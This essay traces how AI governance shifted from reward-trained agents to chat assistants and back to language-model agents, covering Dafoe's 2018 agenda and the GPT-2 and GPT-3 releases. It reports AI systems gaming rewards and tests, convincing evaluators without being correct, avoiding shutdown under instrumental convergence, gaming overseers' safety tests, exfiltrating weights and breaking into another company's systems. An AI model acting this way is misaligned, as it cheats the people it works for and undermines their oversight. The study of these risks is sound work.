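# How AI governance moved from goal-pursuing agents to chat assistants, and back to agents

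## Goal-pursuing agents and chat assistants

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, company policies and institutions that shape how artificial intelligence (AI) systems are built and used. These rules depend on what their writers think AI systems do, and that has changed twice in about ten years. Until about 2019, much of the thinking about extreme risks from AI was about agents, meaning AI systems that choose a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction between steps. Then chat assistants, most notably ChatGPT, reached the public. They produce text for a person to read, so governance turned to what people might do with that text. Since 2023, developers have been connecting the same kind of model to tools that turn its output into actions, and the worry about agents has returned.

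### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The goal of training is to maximize total reward over a series of actions, so the system can learn to give up a little reward now for more later. The designers have to specify how to score the task, but not how to do it.

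OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game that human players understand as a boat race. They try to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared, as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Although the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

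This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The training had worked in that the agent became very good at what the score measured. Clark and Amodei argued that designers can seldom capture exactly what they want, so they fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". A 2018 research agenda for AI governance borrowed the example, and OpenAI used it again in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) when explaining the conduct of its own agents.

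The boat that went in circles did no harm. Six months before that example became public, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described how the same fault might appear in an imaginary office cleaning robot. The robot earns reward when it detects no mess, so it might disable its own vision, cover the mess with something it cannot see through, or hide from people who would point out new messes. In each case, the robot interferes with how it or anyone else would find out that the job had not been done.

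Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system is disposed to do and what its makers or users intend. An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from a sensible reward. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

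People who worried about much more capable systems understandably had agents in mind. Amodei and colleagues thought that a system that only gives people recommendations has relatively limited potential to cause harm, whereas one that directly controls, say, an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. A few years later, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) found in *Alignment of Language Agents* that alignment research had mostly assumed a "delegate agent", which acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world.

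### From predicting text to answering questions

A chat assistant begins as a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. During training, an algorithm strengthens or weakens the model's internal connections to make the correct prediction more likely. After a vast number of examples, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but a plausible continuation may not help the user. Given a question, the model may answer it or produce more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

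*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI closed this gap. The researchers started from GPT-3, the company's large language model of 2020, and hired 40 contractors. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then the language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model toward higher scores. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers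 inside a model).

So the last step in making a chat assistant is the kind of training that sent the boat in circles. Ouyang and colleagues note that the technique was originally used to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Clark and Amodei had listed human feedback among the possible fixes for the boat's behaviour. Chat assistants therefore differ from the older agents in degree. An assistant gets most of its knowledge from predicting text, its reward stands in for human judgement of an answer, and each attempt in the method above was a single reply rather than a long series of actions.

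Reward hacking can persist even when humans judge a system's answers, because their approval is also a proxy for correctness. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at answering correctly.

The assistant differed from goal-pursuing agents in that its output went to a reader. Kenton and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, chose to study such text-only systems partly because they seemed easier to control. But they disputed the idea that text alone could do little harm, since it could still deceive and manipulate people. They also conceded that text-only systems were not clearly separate from systems that act, because someone could always connect the text output to a machine.

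### From answering to acting

In 2023 a handful of open-source projects, such as AutoGPT, used software to turn language models into goal-pursuing agents. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains how this works. A programmer writes fairly simple software, called scaffolding, around a language model. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model still only produces text, but the text may be a command. The scaffolding carries out the command and passes the result back to the model, which produces the next command, until the system reaches the goal or gets stuck. Toner and colleagues note that this arrangement fits the classic loop of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts on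 an environment and receives its new state.

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that its output becomes actions. It also needs memory. An assistant works from the current conversation, while an agent on a long job can save notes and come back to them.

The early agents mostly got stuck. At the Georgetown workshop in May 2024, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete a twenty-step task without error only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). At 99.5 percent per step, the figure is about 90 percent, so a modest gain in reliability can make an agent practical to use.

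Part of the gain since then has come from training, which changes the model itself, while scaffolding changes only what the model's output does. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, especially in mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When the task is a whole piece of software work, the model takes many actions before it is scored. This brings back the long series of moves and the automatic scoring of the boat race, in a system that can write code and use a computer.

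The return to agents also brings back cheating. OpenAI found that one agent being trained to recreate a software package had exploited a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. Fortune (2026) reported that METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, could not confidently assess the abilities of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often.

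### One request, three systems

Suppose that an online shop has a faulty checkout program, and some customers pay twice. The programmer in charge wants it fixed.

A reward-trained agent of the CoastRunners generation was never a realistic candidate for this job. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that earlier agents typically handled a narrow set of tasks, while those built on language models attempt far more, including software engineering. To try the older kind anyway, the programmer would turn the repair into a game in which the moves are edits to the program and the reward is the number of automatic tests the program passes. The agent would make edits by trial and error, each taking effect at once, and she would see a score and eventually a finished program. If one of the tests checked that no customer pays twice, a program that charged no customers at all would pass it.

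With a chat assistant, she pastes the code into a window and describes the fault, and the assistant replies with a corrected version. Nothing in the shop changes until she has read the suggestion, perhaps tried it on a copy, and decided to use it. How much this review protects the shop depends on how carefully she reads, and Bengio and colleagues warn that users tend to trust confident-sounding output uncritically.

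A programmer using a language-model agent types a sentence of instruction and turns to something else. The agent opens files, searches the payment records, edits the program, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again. If it has permission, it puts the new version live. She can require it to ask first, and many programmers would. Even so, by the time she looks at the proposed repair, the agent may have run dozens of commands on a machine that holds customers' data. She can still reject the repair, but it is too late to stop those commands. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that agents used to finish quickly with people meaningfully involved, but that long stretches of unsupervised work are now increasingly common.

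### Two pictures of the danger

These systems have given rise to two views of where harm comes from. In the agent-centred threat picture, the main danger is an AI system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, while in the assistant-centred threat picture it is what people do with a model's answers, or what those answers do to people. Much of the assistant-centred picture concerns misuse, which is harm a person causes on purpose with an AI system's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks from very capable AI, separates misuse from misalignment by whether the adversary is the user or the AI system, because the two require different defences.

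| | Agent-centred threat picture | Assistant-centred threat picture |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A disposition that training produced and the makers did not intend | A user with bad intent, or an answer that misleads or hurts its reader |
| Moment of harm | When the system acts, perhaps before anyone has looked | When a person believes the answer or acts on it |
| Where to intervene | In training, and in the access, permissions and monitoring of the running system | At release and during use: who gets the model, what it refuses, how the company watches for abuse |

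The defences can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems do what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that faithfully serves its user will also serve a malicious one. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle. Shah and colleagues expect real cases to mix misalignment and misuse, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company.

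The most serious outcome in the agent-centred view is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's direction and is hard to stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The propensity could come from misalignment or from a person instructing the system to undermine control. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others find the whole scenario implausible. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

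Technical safety work tries to make such outcomes less likely by changing the system or its surroundings, for example with a better reward, a program that monitors the agent's commands, or a sealed-off computer for it to work in. Governance decides who must take such measures, who checks that they have, and what happens if they haven't. Shah and colleagues call their technical programme only half of the picture, because without agreed standards competition could push companies into a race to the bottom on safety. In the online shop example, an engineer can build an agent that asks before it touches live payments, but governance decides whether a company may sell one that doesn't ask. Governance also has to settle who compensates the customers when an agent pursues the programmer's goal in a way she could not have foreseen. Toner and colleagues found that existing law gave no settled answer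 to that question.

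## The 2018 research agenda for AI governance

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, thought scholars were paying almost no attention to questions of AI governance. To draw researchers in, he wrote *AI Governance* (2018), a 53-page agenda of mostly open questions. He credited about forty people with comments and other help, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Dario Amodei of OpenAI and the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. The agenda is therefore a good record of what people who worried about extreme risks from AI took for granted at the time.

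Dafoe wrote for readers who already prioritized extreme risks, and he cautioned that this focus did not mean disaster was likely. He expected AI to become superhuman at most important tasks within the century. In a survey he cited, the median expert put the chance of AI outdoing all humans at all tasks at about 10 percent within a decade and 25 percent within two, though Dafoe did not consider such forecasts especially reliable.

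Dafoe divided the field into three clusters and compared them to the work of building a city. Research on the technical landscape, like studying the price and strength of steel, covers what AI systems could do, how soon, and what it would take to make them safe. Research on AI politics covers firms, governments, researchers and the public, who want different things from AI just as developers, residents and businesses want different things from a city. Research on ideal governance is like drawing the master plan that all of them might accept if they could cooperate. Dafoe admitted that this cluster was the least developed. He placed safety in the technical landscape, where he said the most about the kind of AI system he had in mind.

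### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk. The first is irreversible totalitarianism, in which rulers use lie detection, social manipulation, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons to hold on to power. A dictator with such weapons would no longer need the consent of officers and soldiers, which has historically been a check on leaders. The second is war between great powers, because AI might give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, or speed up a crisis until people cannot manage it. The third is that someone builds broadly superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values, which could cause human extinction. The fourth is that competition could erode values, because actors repeatedly have to choose between what they ultimately care about and keeping up with their rivals, and those that keep up sacrifice a little more of what they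 care about each time.

Most of the risks on Dafoe's list would have applied whatever kind of AI system arrived. Only the misaligned superhuman system has to be an agent with a goal its makers did not intend. Autonomous weapons are agents too, but in Dafoe's scenario they are dangerous because they obey. A surveillance state could do much of its monitoring with programs that recognize faces. Competition can erode people's values even if their machines have no goals. Even the misalignment risk depends partly on human conduct, because Dafoe thought it would be much greater if laboratories and countries were racing and skimped on safety.

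### Systems that are too dumb or too clever

In the safety section, Dafoe separated accidents that happen because the AI is "too dumb" from accidents that happen because it is "too clever". His examples of AI that is too dumb were image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with subtle changes to a picture, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users to make offensive statements. He also mentioned the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading produced 20,000 erroneous trades and American markets suddenly lost about a trillion dollars. Automatic safety mechanisms ended the crash before any person stepped in.

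Dafoe expected more advanced systems to overcome some of these faults but to be clever enough for reward hacking. His examples included OpenAI's boat and two from artificial evolution, in which a computer varies a population of designs and keeps those that score best. Researchers trying to evolve an oscillating circuit got one that picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead. A tic-tac-toe program evolved to beat its rivals by overloading their memory. Neither evolutionary example involved reinforcement learning, which suggests that reward hacking comes from optimizing hard for a score, whatever the training method.

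Tay was the only chatbot among these examples, and Dafoe grouped it with the faults that progress might fix. That seems wrong in hindsight, because Tay misbehaved as a result of what its users taught it, and a more capable chatbot can also learn bad things from people.

Dafoe quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain the clever kind of accident. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. For instance, a delivery planner scored only on speed may leave drivers no time to rest.

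Amodei and colleagues had worked on this problem, which they called negative side effects, in 2016. In their example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, so it knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for everything else that might break. A general penalty for changing the surroundings would be better but is hard to write. If the penalty compares the room with its original state, the robot will also resist changes that people make. If it compares the room with what would have happened had the robot stood still, the designer has to define standing still for a robot carrying something heavy.

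They also considered penalizing an agent's empowerment, a measure of its influence. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how many bits of difference its choices can make. But this doesn't account for how large the effects are. An agent that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes has one bit of empowerment, because it has two options and log₂ 2 = 1.

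Side effects and reward hacking both start from a wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues added three problems. People may know what they want but be unable to check often enough during training whether the system is doing it. An agent may do damage while experimenting, as when the cleaning robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet. And a system may behave badly in a setting unlike the one it trained in. Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out superintelligence because they thought such extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses these categories and the cleaning robot example, although the systems it deals with are assistants.

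### Why most goals favour resources and survival

Bostrom, who was at the same Oxford institute as Dafoe, supplied the extreme scenario. He set out the argument in a few pages of *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it famous. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis was that almost any level of this skill could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent system could have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal.

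His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. The agent that calculates pi may place no value on its own survival, but it has a reason to avoid shutdown because it will produce no more digits once it is switched off. It also has a reason to protect its current goal, because it will stop working on pi if someone gives it a new one. More computers, better technology and better reasoning would all help it produce more digits, so it has a reason to seek those too. An agent that makes paperclips would have the same intermediate goals for the same reasons.

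A modest goal does not necessarily stop an agent from acquiring resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification. Checking again makes success slightly more likely, so if the agent has nothing more valuable to do, it will keep acquiring resources for more checks.

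The agent would see people as a possible threat and a source of useful matter. It may cooperate with them only as long as cooperation yields the most digits, so its good conduct in one situation is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. Dafoe carried this idea into his agenda, warning that safety tests might not be enough because a capable system could model its overseers and game their methods.

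Bostrom stated several limits to his claim. An agent that lacks easy ways to get resources, or that has rivals of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile. An agent might also change its final goal, for example to convince a partner that it will keep its word. The argument also applies only to a system that has a final goal extending into the future and plans well enough to see what would serve it. In the book, Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe was the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow later tested that inference with decision theory.

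### Tools and services instead of agents

Karnofsky had challenged the assumption of a final goal before the book appeared. In 2012 he was helping to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making superhuman AI safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it. One of his objections was that its staff seemed to assume that any very capable AI would be an agent.

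Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but leaves the driving to her. He described two programs, an agent and a tool, that both use existing data to calculate which action would maximize some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, so he expected them to be able to do the same with very capable AI. Such a tool would not be pursuing any outcome, so it would have no reason to trick its user.

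Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would have to act in order to gather data. He replied that it could recommend what to collect and let people decide, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. This fairly describes how a tool gradually becomes an agent. Others had said that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's safety theories too, and that the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answer may have been a good reason not to fund the institute, but it turns a question of software design into one of governance, because somebody has to have the power to stop them.

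Eric Drexler, a colleague of Dafoe's, developed a similar idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, including services that develop new services. Together they might do whatever people want from a superintelligent agent, without any single system pursuing a goal across all of them. Dafoe knew this work from drafts and listed AI services among the ways of limiting what a system can do. In a later post, quoted in the forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler wrote that he assumed the importance of concerns about dangerous agents.

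The fullest reply to Karnofsky was *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Gwern argued that tools were possible but would lose to agents, partly because people are slow. If human review takes a fraction *h* of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast, so when review takes half the time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. As machines improve, *h* grows, and removing the reviewer becomes the obvious way to save time. The reviewer may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern wrote that from about 2007, people in chess tournaments for human-computer teams were increasingly losing games through their own errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

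Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses which data to study and which experiments to run can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. That holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when acting does not help, and the agent could still be less safe. Gwern conceded that law and the fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to agents, but thought the pressure to build them would remain.

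Karnofsky and Gwern were each right about part of what followed. Chat assistants, which were tools in Karnofsky's sense, reached the public first. Then companies connected them to browsers and code, much as Gwern's commercial argument implied. Gwern's argument about intelligence held up less well at first, because language models got most of their ability by predicting human-written text. A later survey of the field, *Advanced AI governance*, lists training by reward in rich environments as one of ten proposed routes to advanced AI, and notes that most recent attention has gone to giving existing methods more data and computing power.

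### Which questions needed an agent

Some of Dafoe's questions make sense only if the system has a goal of its own. He asked how to keep a system open to correction and how to specify its values. He wondered whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, so that non-experts could judge the objectives and rival states could inspect them without learning many technical secrets. He also foresaw explicit negotiations over a system's goals. These ideas suit an agent whose designers wrote down a reward, but nobody can infer a language model's aims from the task of predicting text.

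Racing is a concern with any kind of AI system. Dafoe defined a technology race by the large gains from being ahead, which tempt competitors to give up caution. How much they give up depends on the cost of safety. He described a range of opinion on that cost, with estimates for preventing catastrophe running from 1 to 10 percent of a system's development cost to more than 100 percent, and he included "we don't know" as a possible answer. He also asked whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead.

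The questions about verification apply just as easily. Dafoe described four possible international bodies, from weakest to strongest. The first would set safety standards, the second would also check compliance and authorize sanctions, the third would enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology. He thought agreement was more likely where violations are quick and easy to detect. He found AI less promising than other fields in this respect, though technical work might help.

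Measurement also applies to any kind of AI system. Dafoe cited an estimate that the computing power used to train leading systems had doubled every 3.5 months for five years, or grown roughly elevenfold a year. He also wrote that a good warning sign *Y* should appear when an important event *E* is near and be absent when it isn't, so P(*Y* | *E*) and P(not *Y* | not *E*) should both be close to 1. A sign fails if developers can reach the target some other way, which was also the weakness of the boat's score.

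Dafoe's lists of capabilities remained the most relevant part of the agenda. He asked readers to imagine a laboratory that expects a breakthrough within 6 to 24 months, and listed what its systems might be able to do. The lists included cyber-operations, persuasion and AI research, all of which developers later covered when they began testing language models for dangerous abilities. The lists did not include helping an ordinary user make a biological weapon. Dafoe mentioned synthetic biology, but as a separate technology that an AI system built for research might unlock. He covered misuse by individuals mainly in passing and in his reading list, which includes a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

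He came close to foreseeing how language models would arise. Among the possible causes of sudden progress, he listed a "data overhang", a store of unused material, such as digitized textbooks and the internet, that a system could use once it was able to read it. But he placed personal AI advisers late in the sequence because he thought they might need something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason broadly across domains. ChatGPT was advising the public four years later. In the agenda, he didn't ask what an adviser should refuse to tell its user.

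### The same list in 2025

In May 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published its own agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The agenda collects about 400 research questions and names four core risks, three of which closely match Dafoe's.

| Dafoe, 2018 | Barnett and Scher, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Robust totalitarianism | Authoritarianism and lock-in of harmful values |
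| Great-power war | War between great powers |
| Superhuman systems not aligned with human values | Loss of control |
| Erosion of values through competition | No separate entry, though racing appears as a cause of other risks |
| No separate entry | Misuse by malicious or incautious actors |

Misuse, the new entry, belongs to the assistant-centred picture. Barnett and Scher worried that companies would openly release highly capable models and that malicious people would use them to develop biological weapons. They also rated each risk under four possible futures. They rated misuse and loss of control as high if governments keep regulation light, as they mostly did in 2025. Under an American government project, they rated misuse as low, because fewer people would have access to the models, but loss of control, war and lock-in as high. These ratings are their own judgements rather than measurements,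 but they fit the view that misuse and misalignment need different defences.

The two agendas differ more in confidence than in content. Dafoe did not rank misalignment above his other three risks, and he allowed that safety might turn out to be easy. Barnett and Scher called loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Karnofsky described much the same view when he criticized their institute in 2012, so some of the difference comes from the institute rather than from the seven years between the documents.

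Barnett and Scher's main proposal also has a precedent in Dafoe's agenda. Dafoe had suggested that security might require extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down readily, and had asked which arrangement would infringe least on people's freedom. Barnett and Scher wanted governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI development everywhere. They proposed enforcing a halt through controls on specialized chips, whereas Dafoe had treated computing power mostly as something to measure.

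## The staged release of GPT-2 and controlled access to GPT-3 (2019–2021)

Dafoe gave misuse by individuals little room in his agenda, perhaps because he and 25 others had just written a separate report on it, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report appeared a year before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. It covered only cases in which a person or organization uses AI, or breaks into someone else's AI system, to undermine another's security. It left out accidents, which the literature on AI safety already addressed, and was limited to technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years.

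Two examples of a cleaning robot show the change of emphasis. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues imagined one that hides messes to earn more reward. In the 2018 report, which Amodei co-wrote, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot and sends it into a government ministry. It sweeps the corridors alongside the ministry's own robots. When it recognizes the finance minister, the bomb explodes and kills her. This robot does exactly what its owner wants, so it is not misaligned.

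Brundage and colleagues expected AI to let attackers tailor their attacks to many victims at once. Without it, a fraudster must choose between sending one crude message to a million people and studying a single victim to write a message that seems to come from a co-worker. The tailored message works better but takes skilled labour. If software did the research and writing, the fraudster could tailor every message, even to people whose language he doesn't speak.

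Brundage and colleagues also asked whether AI researchers should keep publishing everything. One option was to assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Another was "central access licensing", in which customers use a program on the provider's computers without receiving a copy. The group warned that companies might cite misuse to justify secrecy they wanted for competitive reasons. They also doubted that limiting the spread of code could fully work, since a determined attacker might steal it. Within two and a half years, OpenAI had tried versions of both options. Brundage and two of those colleagues, Clark and Amodei, signed its announcement of GPT-2.

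### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had no goal like that of Bostrom's paperclip maker, and nobody had trained it to follow instructions. It continued whatever text a person gave it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), reported that it produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

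OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abuse. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, training code and data, and published only a technical paper and a much smaller model. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

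In May, OpenAI turned the delay into a policy of staged release, publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each stage to study the effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, describes the pauses as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. The credibility scores below come from a survey by Cornell University researchers, who asked people to rate GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale.

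| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Cornell was one of four outside partners that studied the larger models. In an earlier Cornell test, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November it was more inclined to release the full model, because that model scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility in the survey than the half-size version.

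That comparison is reasonable for judging how much harm one more release would add. But it cannot show whether the half-size model should have been public, and a developer that always compares a model with its previous release can add a lot of harm over many releases, even if each one adds only a little.

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested how GPT-2 could be deliberately misused. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on chosen texts) and got it to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas studied how easily software could detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

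OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but it thought that a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent. If GPT-2 generated 1 percent of a million posts, a detector that was right about 95 percent of machine posts and 95 percent of human ones would flag 9,500 machine posts and 49,500 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine posts and 990 human ones.

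When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for this and no actual cases. The lack of evidence doesn't show that the delay prevented anything. Spammers may have had cheaper methods, or the text may have been too unreliable to be useful. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

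Holding back the weights also mattered less as the year went on. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

### Publicity stunt or precedent

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the decision from the start. VentureBeat reported that some of them, including François Chollet, who created the popular programming library Keras, called it an irresponsible publicity stunt that spread fear. OpenAI had made this charge easier to believe by giving some journalists the full model before the announcement, while researchers outside OpenAI got only the small one.

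The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected that OpenAI had published a list of dangers but no rigorous assessment of them. It argued that independent researchers could not check the dangers or look for remedies without the model, while powerful organizations could build models of their own. EFF also feared that other companies would take the decision as permission to publish less.

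OpenAI had described its caution as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for when a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. EFF pointed out that nobody can repair society's vulnerability to convincing fake news like a software flaw, and that OpenAI had given no date for full publication. OpenAI addressed some of EFF's complaints within months. It began sharing the larger models with outside researchers in May, and said in August that it planned to release the last one in a few months.

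*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay by Hugh Zhang in the online magazine The Gradient, argued instead that publicity helps protect people from deceptive technologies. Zhang distinguished these from destructive technologies. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with edited photos, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons protects no one from fallout. He also judged that none of GPT-2's published samples was good enough for direct misuse. He seems to have been right about GPT-2, but his argument about publicity doesn't cover every use that OpenAI feared. Spam is a nuisance even to people who recognize it, and readers who learn to doubt everything will also doubt accurate information.

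The same magazine carried a defence, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), which argued that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. People who worked on AI policy mostly agreed with OpenAI. CSET, the Georgetown centre for technology and security, reported in a review of the year that these people welcomed an attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky.

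There is some evidence that the precedent took hold. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking with the company and others. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back their larger models. But these choices were voluntary, and the field did not settle on firm rules.

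The developer still chose who could test the model before everyone else. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, suggested giving that choice to a neutral board. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

### GPT-3 stays on the server

In a 2019 report, OpenAI judged both staged release and research partnerships worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. But the company chose another method for GPT-3, a much more capable model. In June 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and offered access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send in text and get text back. The first reason OpenAI (2020) gave was that selling access would help pay for its research. The other two were that few organizations could afford to run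 such large models themselves, and that OpenAI could respond to misuse after release, which is hardly possible once people have downloaded a model.

This arrangement allowed several deployment controls, or limits on who may use a model and for what. At first, OpenAI admitted only approved customers. Before a customer's application could go live, the company asked who would use it and how risky and open-ended it was. It could limit how many requests each customer made, watch for forbidden uses such as spam and harassment, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. In a submission to the American government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt foreign state hackers who were using its later models to help with their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing.

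Controlled access cannot prevent every harm. OpenAI cannot recall propaganda after a customer has copied it, and a customer can lie about what an application is for. A leak of the model's weights can also end all the controls at once. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

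The controls also rested on the assumption that the danger lay in what customers might do. Vetting customers does not address faults in the model, though monitoring use and withdrawing access could help with those. OpenAI considered open-ended applications the easiest to misuse. To make them safer, it suggested keeping a person in the loop, limiting the topics and capping the length of inputs and outputs. A language-model agent that spends hours working alone on a company's software operates without most of these limits.

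### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, turned the GPT-3 arrangement into a general theory. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them the underlying file, which they could copy and change. He compared this with laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each order for dangerous sequences.

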